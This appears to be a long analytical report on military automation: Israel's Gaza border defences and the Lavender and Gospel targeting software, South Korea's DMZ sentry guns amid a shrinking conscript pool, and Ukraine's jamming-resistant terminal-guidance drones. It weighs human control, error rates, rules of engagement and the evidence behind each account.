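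A gun that fired without an operator could have kept shooting after it lost its communications link, but it would still have needed a working camera, and Hamas's drones attacked the cameras. It would also have stood beside the fence on quieter days in earlier years, when most of the people who came near were farmers or protesters. In 2018 and 2019, thousands of Palestinians gathered there almost every week. Israel would have had to accept the risk of the gun firing into those crowds in exchange for an uncertain benefit on 7 October.

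### More soldiers and more territory

The published lessons of 7 October mostly point away from automating the border further, despite Israel's record of responding to danger with automation. An Israeli official told JNS that the army must never again let a threat develop near the border, even if this means giving up temporary quiet, because one cannot "conflict manage" an enemy "whose goal is your destruction". The inquiry into the outpost at Nahal Oz recommended mandatory standards for border bases, with more armoured buildings and combat trenches. The Media Line's *IDF Review Outlines Chain of Failures on October 7* describes further corrective steps by Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, who traced the disaster to systemic breakdowns.

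Israel's front line has moved from the fence into Gaza, which is the biggest change on the ground. Israeli troops cleared a buffer strip inside the territory during the war, and under the ceasefire of October 2025 they pulled back only to a line that left Israel holding slightly more than half of Gaza. Holding this area takes many more soldiers than the old system did, and Israel chose to do it while its army was already struggling to find enough reservists. The idea that states automate their borders to save soldiers fits the 2021 barrier quite well but not this deployment.

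The army's appetite for automation showed up somewhere else, in the intelligence rooms that chose what to bomb.

### How Gospel and Lavender propose targets

Israel has used two well-known targeting programs in Gaza. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings from which the army believes militants operate, and Lavender marks people. Both only propose targets, so neither is an autonomous weapon.

Israeli intelligence officers wanted targeting software well before the war. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, cites a 2021 book by a "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom he identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Y.S. complains of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An air force that can strike hundreds of targets a day soon runs out of them if a team of analysts needs days to prepare each one.

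According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the army had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza by mid-December 2023, and it credited Gospel with helping to identify combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

Lavender is more controversial, and most of what the public knows about it comes from Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims.

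By their account, the software learns from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It looks for features these members share, then searches for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. The 2021 book gives examples of possible features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender gives almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

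About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these names by hand and found that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name, according to +972 Magazine. Four of the six officers said the software had marked about 37,000 people, most of them junior.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them were not militants. The rate may not have held, because officers moved the threshold. A senior officer, "B.", said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 people score above 90 and 900 of them are militants. If officers lower the threshold to 80 and add 1,000 more names, only 600 of them militants, the list has 500 errors in 2,000, or 25 per cent. The size of the list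 also rose and fell with the threshold, and 37,000 was its peak.

The other reason is that the error rate depends on whom the army counted as a militant. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that the team counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A check that used the same loose definition could count a civil defence worker as a correctly identified militant.

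Next, an officer reviewed the name. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, since neither group has women in its military wing. He could often do this by listening to a voice. At that pace, ten officers working eight hours a day could review 37,000 names in under three days. At an hour per name, they would need more than 460 days.

The check could catch only one kind of mistake. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, and a male voice could not reveal this. Unlike the Iron Dome lieutenant who consulted a technician at Eilat, B. by his own account added nothing except "a stamp of approval".

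The 20-second figure comes from one officer and may not apply to every review in the war. But several of the other officers agreed that, for junior targets, the only check required before considering civilian harm was that the target was male.

Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", then tracked marked men and sent an alert when one seemed to have entered his family home, where the army found it easier to locate him than on a battlefield. The officers said the air force usually bombed junior targets with cheaper unguided bombs, which could bring down the whole house. Sometimes the man had left before the strike and nobody had checked again.

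People still made important decisions in this process, sometimes casually. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative.

### What the army denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says it is "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

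Parts of this account are compatible with what the six officers said. None of them claimed that Lavender launched strikes, and people can skip checks even when a directive requires them for each target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts. They conflict most directly over whether officers had to look at the underlying intelligence, and outsiders cannot settle that without the army's records.

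One part of the army's denial looks weak, its statement to The Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about software that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to +972 Magazine, which obtained footage. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The army first used the tool in May 2021, to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. Before that denial, in November 2023, the army had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". The statement is quoted in an interview with Abraham, which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

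Legal critics fault the software's design as well as the way officers used it. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law. An article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, makes a narrower argument about facial recognition, which may feed into Lavender. It argues that such software can establish who someone is, but not whether the law protects him at that moment, for instance because he is wounded and out of the fight. This is a persuasive argument for having a person check, but it does not show that the software is unlawful if someone really does.

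### Looser limits on civilian deaths

Before a strike, armies estimate how many civilians it may kill and set a level above which a more senior officer must approve it. For low-ranking militants, Israel's level had been close to zero. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. For comparison, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

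The New York Times reached a similar finding in December 2024 with a much larger group of sources, more than 100 soldiers and officials. AAP's summary, *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, reports that immediately after the Hamas attack, the army authorised mid-ranking officers to hit a wide range of military targets where up to 20 civilians were at risk. The officers could now bomb rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting to find them alone outside.

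Country News reported from the same investigation that the army also dropped its limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day. This may have mattered as much as the limit per strike. If officers bomb 50 commanders and may risk 20 civilians each time, they endanger at most 1,000 civilians. If they may risk only five each time but bomb 1,000 junior targets, the maximum is 5,000. A daily cap would have restrained the second policy, but without one the permitted total grew with the number of names on the list.

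According to The Forward, the army confirmed to The New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement, but said it had always followed the law and that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed about Hamas, saying its tunnels run under hospitals and schools. But they also said the army often chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

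Some evidence of the effect does not depend on Israeli insiders. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, describes how the newspaper used the group's data. Airwars had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. Its records cannot show what an officer expected before giving the order.

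Later testimony broadly supports this account. The Independent reported that at least a dozen soldiers spoke in an ITV documentary, including a lieutenant colonel who said he believed there was "no limit" on collateral damage. In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a film named after the Hebrew acronym for expected civilian deaths in a strike. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports the officers' claim that the words "daddy's home", picked up on a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike.

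The film features 24 soldiers, but only part of their testimony is new, which limits how far it corroborates the six from 2024. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they had already published some of it in earlier investigations. The army disputed the allegations when The Guardian put the film online in December 2026, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

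The death toll in Gaza is less disputed than it was. Gaza's health authorities put it at more than 73,000 by September 2026, and Israeli officers had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 in January. The two sides disagree on how many of the dead were militants.

### Did the software or the rules change more?

Some argue that software reduced human judgement in this war, others that commanders who thought the state was in danger changed the rules that people applied. These can both be true, but the order of events suggests that the rule changes came first.

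| Date | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | The army uses software that ranks people by likeness to known militants | +972 Magazine |
| 7 October 2023, within hours | The army permits strikes on fairly junior targets that may harm up to 20 civilians | Airwars |
| 17 October 2023 | The army authorises about 300 civilian deaths to kill one brigade commander | +972 Magazine |
| About 21 October 2023 | Officers may adopt Lavender's lists without checking the raw intelligence | +972 Magazine |

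The army introduced the new limits about two weeks before it gave general approval to use Lavender's lists. It had also decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home, a designation previously reserved for senior commanders. According to Abraham's sources, this made the target list far too long for analysts to handle, so the army turned to Lavender.

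Some of the deadliest strikes also had little to do with Lavender. Ayman Nofal, the commander killed on 17 October, was a senior figure whom the army did not need an algorithm to identify. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, based on accounts from 15 intelligence officers, reports that the army authorised "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths to reach senior commanders in tunnels. In those cases people bombed a wide area because they knew they did not have an exact location.

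The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One, "E.", said it ended after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah. If so, much of it happened before the army gave Lavender its general approval. Another said the army was tracking everyone on Lavender's lists a few weeks into the war, which would mean the software played a far larger part.

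The strongest argument for blaming the software concerns scale. According to an article in the NZ Herald, some people familiar with the army's practices said automation enabled the higher tolerance for civilian deaths because it made large numbers of targets easy to produce. Ben Daniel, a fierce critic of the war, goes further in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). Two days into the war, Netanyahu reportedly asked why the army had struck only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, replied that it did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many in 35 days as in the 51-day war of 2014. This was about 430 a day, roughly three times the 2014 rate or more.

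Ben Daniel concludes that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI. That is hard to accept in full, since Netanyahu reportedly replied to Halevi that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, which an air force can do without a list of names. Ben Daniel argues more convincingly that when officers approve thousands of strikes one at a time, each with its own file and permitted number of deaths, nobody has to judge the total.

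The evidence that the rules changed is stronger than the evidence that software displaced judgement. It includes the army's own confirmation, more than 100 interviews by a newspaper that had no part in Abraham's work, and strike records from outside Israel. The evidence about software is credible, but its most specific parts come from a handful of anonymous officers, and the army denies them.

It is harder to establish that fear for the state's survival caused the change. All of Abraham's sources in 2024 said the Hamas attack had greatly influenced the rules, and in late October 2023 Netanyahu called the war Israel's second war of independence. But the officers spoke more of grief, revenge and pressure from above. B. said everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical tool more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Abraham and Szor reject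 fear as an explanation and argue that killing civilians was intentional, which Israel denies. Hamas alone could hardly have destroyed the state, but E. said the army also feared a war with Hezbollah.

The Israeli army began using an algorithm to rank people in 2021, when its leaders thought they could contain Gaza. Within a few hours of the 7 October attack, the army raised the number of civilians its officers were allowed to kill. About two weeks after the attack, it let officers adopt the algorithm's lists almost unchecked, where previously the algorithm had been an auxiliary tool.

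## South Korea's sentry guns and its shrinking army

South Korea also built a gun to guard a hostile border where one mistaken shot could restart a war. The demilitarised zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas is about 248 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, with fences and minefields inside it and large armies on either side. The South tested its SGR-A1 sentry gun there in 2010, but kept relying mainly on soldiers. It now plans to remove most of those soldiers, largely because its population of young men is shrinking.

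### The SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's arms maker, began developing the SGR-A1 sentry gun with Korea University in 2003. The gun was fairly simple to build because it stands in a fixed position, so it needs no legs or wheels and can draw power from a cable. The army began its trial in mid-2010 at a guard post in the central part of the Demilitarized Zone, though The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) had predicted that the gun would be at the border by the end of 2007.

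When the system's heat and motion detectors pick up a person, it alerts a command centre. An operator there watches the video and can talk to the intruder through the robot. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the system treats anyone who enters the DMZ as an enemy, then tries to identify the person by voice recognition and an access code. In the 2010 trial, an operator who still could not identify the intruder could order the robot to fire.

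The SGR-A1's main weapon is a K3, a South Korean light machine gun. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to provide killer-robots to watch Korean DMZ* says its colour camera can detect movement up to 500 metres away, while other published figures go up to 4 kilometres by day and 2 kilometres at night. The figures may differ because they describe different sensors, or because noticing a warm shape is possible at a greater distance than recognising a person. The gun is accurate only to several hundred metres, so at longer distances the SGR-A1 serves as a lookout.

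SlashGear's *Everything We Know About Samsung's Machine Gun Robots* gives a price of about $200,000 per unit in 2006 and says the robots were meant to assist human guards and eventually replace them. By the 2010 trial, the reported price was 400 million won, or about $330,000. Stilwell, writing on the military website We Are The Mighty, quotes Samsung Techwin's spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, as saying that soldiers fall asleep and lose concentration, whereas the robot's automatic surveillance "doesn't leave room for anything resembling human laziness". His argument supports automating surveillance but has no bearing on who should decide to fire.

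### Could it fire without a person?

The best-known evidence for an automatic mode is a 2007 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. It quoted a Samsung Techwin engineer, Myung Ho Yoo, who said a human should make the final decision to shoot. The article then added that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision without a human. Many later accounts repeat this claim, so they add little evidence.

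In 2010 Huh said the robots could watch automatically but could not fire automatically at what they detected. Officials described the trial the same way, with an operator giving the order to fire. Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote that the robot could fire "if a human grants the command", and called it a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon. This description carries some weight because Human Rights Watch campaigns against fully autonomous weapons and would have had good reason to say so if the robot were already one.

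These accounts are compatible if the 2007 prototype had an automatic mode that was removed or locked in the army's 2010 version. The designers seem to have had automatic fire in mind. Samsung's demonstrations showed the robot recognising a person with raised hands as surrendering, and Human Rights Watch published a photograph of such a test. A gun that fires by itself would need this feature, while an operator watching a video feed hardly would. Samsung might also have included it to impress buyers.

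The SGR-A1 could therefore probably have fired by itself with modest changes, and the South Korean army probably used it with a human in the loop. There is no public record of one shooting anybody in either mode. It is also unclear how many the army kept after the trial, because the details are secret. Articles that describe the border as lined with killer robots go well beyond the public evidence.

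### Who crosses the demilitarised zone

A strip of land that almost nobody may enter seems an ideal place for an automatic gun. The software would only have to tell people from animals, not fighters from farmers as it would at Gaza.

Harmless people enter the DMZ. Daeseong-dong, a South Korean farming village of roughly 140 people, lies inside it, and South Korean patrols and the UN Command, which oversees the armistice, work in the zone. North Koreans also cross it to defect. In 2012 a North Korean soldier climbed the fences unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks. In July 2025 South Korean troops spent about 20 hours tracking a North Korean civilian and guiding him to safety. Few defectors would know an access code, and a frightened person may run or hide when challenged over a loudspeaker.

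Enemy soldiers can also cross by accident. In June 2024 groups of 20 or more North Korean soldiers, many carrying tools, crossed the Military Demarcation Line, the border that runs through the middle of the zone. The South's military judged that the crossings were probably unintentional, because undergrowth hid the markers. Its troops fired warning shots and the North Koreans went back, whereas an automatic gun set to treat anyone crossing as hostile might have killed them.

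Suppose 1,000 people come into view of the guns in a year and only five are attackers. Software that recognises every attacker and misjudges 1 per cent of the others would target five attackers and about ten harmless people, so about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. In an invasion, nearly everyone coming south would be an enemy soldier, and the same software would be wrong about a much smaller share of its targets. This is a reason to build a gun with an automatic mode but keep that mode off in peacetime. Someone would then have to recognise that a war had started before switching it on.

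The presumption of hostility also conflicts with international humanitarian law, which requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Human guards don't always apply this rule correctly. In 2013, South Korean soldiers shot dead a man who ignored their orders to turn back as he tried to swim across a border river to the North.

The Star's *South Korea to ease civilian curbs along border with North* (2026) reports that the belt south of the border where the army restricts civilian access will narrow from 10 kilometres to an average of six, starting in 2027. The DMZ itself will stay closed, but more people will be close enough to wander towards it.

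An operator usually has time to sort out such cases. Someone walking south from the demarcation line at 4 kilometres an hour takes 30 minutes to cover the 2 kilometres to the edge of the zone, and someone running at 12 kilometres an hour takes ten. The Iron Dome officer at Sderot has only seconds. The need for speed is therefore little reason to remove the operator from a sentry gun, except in a mass attack, when each operator might have dozens of targets at once or lose the link to the gun.

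### Super aEgis II and its cautious buyers

DoDAAM, a smaller South Korean company, unveiled a heavier sentry gun, the Super aEgis II, in 2010. Army Guide's *Super aEgis II Robot* lists a detection range of 3 kilometres by day and 2.2 at night. The system can carry a 12.7-millimetre machine gun, a grenade launcher or small anti-aircraft missiles. Its listed features include automatic detection, tracking and targeting, and "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety".

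Jungsuk Park, a DoDAAM engineer, said in a 2015 BBC report that the original version of the gun had an automatic firing system, but all the customers had asked for safeguards because they feared it might make a mistake. An operator now had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to shoot. The company said its guns protected sites including air bases in the United Arab Emirates, a royal palace in Abu Dhabi and an armoury in Qatar.

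This account comes from the seller, which had an interest in sounding responsible, but Park also volunteered the awkward fact that his company had built a gun to fire by itself. The customers' reasons also make sense, because most people who approach an air base or a palace are staff, drivers and guests, and shooting one of them would be a disaster for whoever had installed the gun.

Buyers, then, set the limit on the Super aEgis II's autonomy. DoDAAM had built in more autonomy than they wanted, although the company faced no imminent attack and the deployments it named were at sites in the Gulf. This looks more like an arms firm trying to outdo its rivals' specifications than a country responding to danger. The safeguards are also adjustable settings, so a frightened enough buyer could presumably ask for them to be removed.

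### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading state-funded university, opened a research centre for defence and artificial intelligence with Hanwha Systems. Hanwha had bought Samsung's arms businesses in 2015, including the maker of the SGR-A1. The centre's planned projects included command systems, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and software to recognise and track objects.

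In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They were also worried because the Hanwha group had made cluster munitions, which most countries have banned.

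KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing "killer robots" and would not research autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. The researchers called off the boycott within a week.

The researchers gave up very little in the boycott and won a public promise. But KAIST kept the centre and its partner, and nobody outside gained the right to inspect the work. A university could also keep such a promise and still supply most of the parts of an autonomous weapon, because software that recognises and tracks objects can be used both to help an operator aim a gun and to let the gun aim itself.

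KAIST has since moved closer to the military, though without breaking its 2018 promise. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) describes five research hubs that the defence ministry is setting up. KAIST will support the Daejeon hub, which will work on "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks without constant instruction. Another hub, in southern Seoul, will work on automated target recognition for the air force.

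### An army short of 20-year-olds

South Korea conscripts young men, so the size of its army depends on how many boys were born about two decades earlier. In 2023 the country's fertility rate was 0.72 children per woman, then its lowest on record. Kim Byung-kyu (2026), in *A warning 10 metres south of the MDL*, writes that the armed forces shrank from about 620,000 people in 2017 to 450,000 in July 2025. Kim, a former soldier who heads a defence research centre at Sungkyunkwan University, notes that this smaller force still guards the same 248-kilometre line.

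Part of that fall was deliberate, as the government had planned a smaller force since the mid-2000s. From 2018 it cut army service from 21 months to 18, which reduces the number of conscripts in uniform by a seventh if the number of recruits each year stays the same. The government would probably not have shortened service if it had expected an imminent invasion.

The next fall will be harder to avoid, as figures from Kim and from Song Dae-sung (2026), in *The military is changing*, show.

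| Year | Men aged 20 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 332,000 | Song |
| 2022 | 257,000 | Song |
| 2025 | about 230,000 | Kim Byung-kyu |
| 2035 | 228,000 (forecast) | Song |
| 2040 | about 140,000 (forecast) | Kim Byung-kyu |
| 2043 | 120,000 (forecast) | Song |

The number of men reaching conscription age hardly changes between 2025 and 2035, then almost halves in eight years. The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026) says the number of conscripts could fall from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000. It bases this on about 118,000 births in 2023, which must count only boys. If nine in ten of those boys serve for a year and a half, the forces will have 118,000 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 159,000 conscripts at any one time, close to the newspaper's estimate.

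In April 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, announced that the number of soldiers guarding the southern fence would fall from 22,000 to about 6,000. TASS's *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage* reported that he set 2040 as the target and promised to move in phases. Stars and Stripes (2026) quotes him as saying that keeping hundreds of thousands of troops lined up along the wire was "physically impossible". The cut would reduce the average from about 89 soldiers per kilometre of border to about 24. If they work in three shifts, the number on duty would fall from about 30 per kilometre to eight.

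Under Ahn's plan, AI would detect anything unusual and mobile troops would respond, so the plan does not need a gun that fires by itself. It has the same weakness that Hamas exploited at Gaza, where cameras and a thin force depended on reserves who arrived hours late. South Korea has had smaller failures, such as in 2021, when coastal cameras picked up a North Korean man in a diving suit several times before soldiers reacted.

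The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* reports that the army is rebuilding guard posts in the DMZ that it demolished under a 2018 agreement with the North, and is equipping them with drones and remotely controlled weapon stations. The military is also buying more drones. The Star's *Seoul to boost drone power* (2026) gives a target of about 60,000 by 2029, after the ministry corrected an earlier figure of 110,000. Most of the roughly 11,000 planned for 2026 appear to be commercial models for training, since Song reports 11,265 of those.

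The army is reorganising as well as buying equipment, as Horowitz's theory predicts for a serious adopter. The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026) describes an uncrewed combat unit formed in January 2026 and an experimental squad of soldiers and robots formed in July. At an exercise in October, drones and unmanned vehicles advanced ahead of the troops, and AI software helped assess hostile drones before lasers and interceptor drones attacked them. The army wants to combine people and machines throughout the force by 2040.

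### Few binding rules at home

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, exempts AI developed and used solely for defence or national security, and a presidential decree sets out what qualifies. The Act's safeguards for risky civilian systems therefore do not apply to sentry guns.

A separate law may fill part of the gap. MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026) reports that 33 lawmakers from the two largest parties submitted a defence AI bill on 27 January. *Defence AI Act to be enacted within the year* (Lee Jong-yoon, 2026) reports that the ministry told parliament in October it wanted the bill passed by the end of the year. The bill's stated aims of a national strategy and safe, reliable systems are much vaguer than a rule about who must approve a shot.

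The ministry does not appear to have published an equivalent of the American directive on autonomous weapons. Seoul has endorsed international declarations that support human responsibility for military AI, but these do not bind its army. In practice, human control at the border depends on military orders and how engineers have configured the equipment, which the government can change without a vote or an announcement.

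Kim Dong-won (2026), in *Defence AI needs a "device to stop it" as autonomy grows*, reports that Kim Myung-joo, who heads South Korea's AI Safety Institute, believes people must be able to stop and check military AI, and to trace what it did, because they will find it hard to take part in every decision. This proposal is realistic, but it accepts a person on the loop, who supervises the system without approving each decision. An operator at a quiet fence has minutes to decide, so there is no need to give up that approval there.

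The ministry's October report also proposed a legal basis for soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, in response to the illegal declaration of martial law in December 2024. Such a right protects people only while soldiers are needed to carry out the orders. An operator could refuse to fire a remote gun, but nobody would be in a position to refuse if the gun fired automatically.

### Is the cause North Korea or the birth rate?

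South Korean officials give both reasons, often together. In February 2026 Ahn listed North Korea's nuclear programme and the declining population among the challenges that would "determine the destiny of South Korea" (New Kerala, 2026). The head of the state institute for defence AI went further in July, calling the military's adoption of AI a matter of survival, according to *Defence AI is a matter of survival, not choice* (Jung Hyun-jung, 2026). Officials who need money for AI have good reason to talk this way, so the timing of decisions is better evidence of their motives.

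South Korea was testing the SGR-A1 sentry gun at the border in 2010. In March of that year a North Korean torpedo sank the South Korean warship Cheonan and killed 46 sailors, and in November the North shelled the island of Yeonpyeong. There is no public sign that the army responded by buying the gun in quantity or letting it fire by itself. This suggests that danger alone did not drive adoption, though neither attack came over the land border, so a sentry gun would not have been an obvious response.

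The plan for the fence follows the decline in births much more closely. Its target year, 2040, falls in the middle of the steepest drop in the number of 20-year-old men, and the ministry is willing to take 14 years to complete the plan. North Korea has become more active at the border, where it has laid mines and built barriers since 2024. The ministry still plans to remove 16,000 guards, which it would be unlikely to do if it were considering only the threat.

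North Korea's actions do explain some of the details. South Korea restored its guard posts in response to the North's border work. The latest push for robots came after a mine injured three South Korean soldiers on 21 September 2026, more than 10 metres inside the southern half of the zone. Kim Byung-kyu writes that investigators concluded North Korea had planted it at least a year earlier. The army chief, Kim Kyu-ha, then told the top American commander in Korea that robots and drones should go in first. The threat also affects spending elsewhere. Lee reports that the budget for countering North Korean nuclear weapons and missiles will grow by 29 per cent in 2027, compared with 8.2 per cent for defence as a whole.

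South Korea wants machines to guard its border fence mainly because it is short of young men, but the fence is guarded because of the threat from North Korea. Other countries with very low birth rates, such as Italy and Japan, have not put remotely operated machine guns along a border.

Fear of war has also made the army careful. The army chief warned that a drone or robot could cross the demarcation line by mistake and set off an incident, and Bahk (2026), in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson*, reports that both commanders wanted thorough testing first. An army this worried about a robot straying over the line is unlikely to want a gun that chooses its own targets. That caution will be harder to maintain with 6,000 guards than with 22,000, because each operator will have more cameras and guns to watch, and an operator who cannot keep up has a reason to let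 the guns fire by themselves.

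## Ukraine: autonomy adopted during an invasion

Ukraine is already at war, so it has no reason to share South Korean commanders' worry that a stray robot could start one. Ukrainian forces now let software fly many of their attack drones for the last few hundred metres or more, mainly because Russian jamming kept cutting drones off from their pilots just before impact. A person still picks the target in most of these attacks, although software has begun to help with that too.

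### Why pilots lose their drones

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives and crash into their targets. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote the study, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

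A pilot and drone exchange commands and video by radio. A jammer drowns out the signal by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. Russian troops protect their most valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone diving at 20 metres a second takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that zone. The pilot cannot see or steer during that time, and the drone usually crashes or misses.

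The link can fail in other ways. A drone that comes down low to attack may drop behind a hill or below the radio horizon. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, complained that Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres.

Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, though highly skilled pilots achieve 30 to 50 per cent.

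### Handing over the last stretch

In 2025 a Russian drone team seemed to have moved into warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka. A Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers stopped both. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the third attempt, by a pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober. They used a Bumblebee, supplied by a venture of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Bober compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa then flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee flew the rest of the way on its own. It lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the wall. The Ukrainians did not know whether it had harmed anyone inside.

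Terminal guidance works much the same way on other drones. The pilot flies towards the target, places a cursor over it and hands over control. The software then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it, so the pilot still chooses the target.

The pilot can still call off the attack if the link to the drone survives. At a test in western Ukraine, a pilot named Janusz twice locked a drone on to a moving car and took back control at the last moment. He could not have done so under jamming. A person is therefore in the loop when the drone locks on, but may be unable to intervene afterwards.

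How long that period lasts depends on the range. NORDA Dynamics, the Ukrainian company that ran the test, makes a guidance module called Underdog that fits on other companies' drones. Early versions could guide a drone for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000 metres. At 20 metres a second, this would increase the time the drone flies alone from 20 seconds to 100. A soldier could surrender or an ambulance could arrive in that time. A Harpy may circle for far longer, sometimes hours, but the longer range that protects the drone from jamming also increases the time between the pilot's decision and the strike.

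### How many drones it takes to hit something

CSIS estimates that terminal guidance raises a drone's success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If every drone has the same chance of success, one hit takes an average of ten drones at a 10 per cent success rate and 1.25 at 80 per cent.

Kirichenko (2025), published by the US Army War College, gave a higher starting figure, writing that AI had raised accuracy from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent.

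| Estimate | Success without guidance | Drones per hit | Success with guidance | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 5–10 | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | about 80% | about 1.25 |

CSIS also says that each target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. That fits a starting success rate of 11 to 12.5 per cent, near the bottom of its range. It also says that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits only the top of the range. From 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

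These figures come from interviews, and the study doesn't say how many flights they are based on. CSIS says that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them. These people know the subject well, but the companies sell guidance modules and the officers want more of them. Kirichenko's numbers may not be an independent check. Max Makarchuk, a Ukrainian defence-technology official, had earlier given the same 30–50 per cent as the current rate and 80 per cent as what AI might achieve, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*. The 30–50 per cent figure matches what CSIS reports for highly skilled pilots, so the two estimates may differ mostly in whose flights they describe.

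The arithmetic also assumes that each drone fails independently of the others. At Borysivka, the same jammers stopped two drones in a row and might have stopped another eight. The average therefore understates how much terminal guidance helps against targets protected by jammers.

On the other hand, a hit may not disable a tank. Ukrainian operators expect these drones to land within a "reasonable radius", so they will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where its armour is weakest. If only half of the hits disabled the tank, even a 75 per cent hit rate would mean an average of 2.7 drones per disabled tank.

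Technicians told The New York Times that the autonomous weapons they work with tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A good pilot with a clear video feed can choose the exact spot to hit, but autonomy could still be a large improvement when jamming cuts the feed, because the pilot then can't hit anything.

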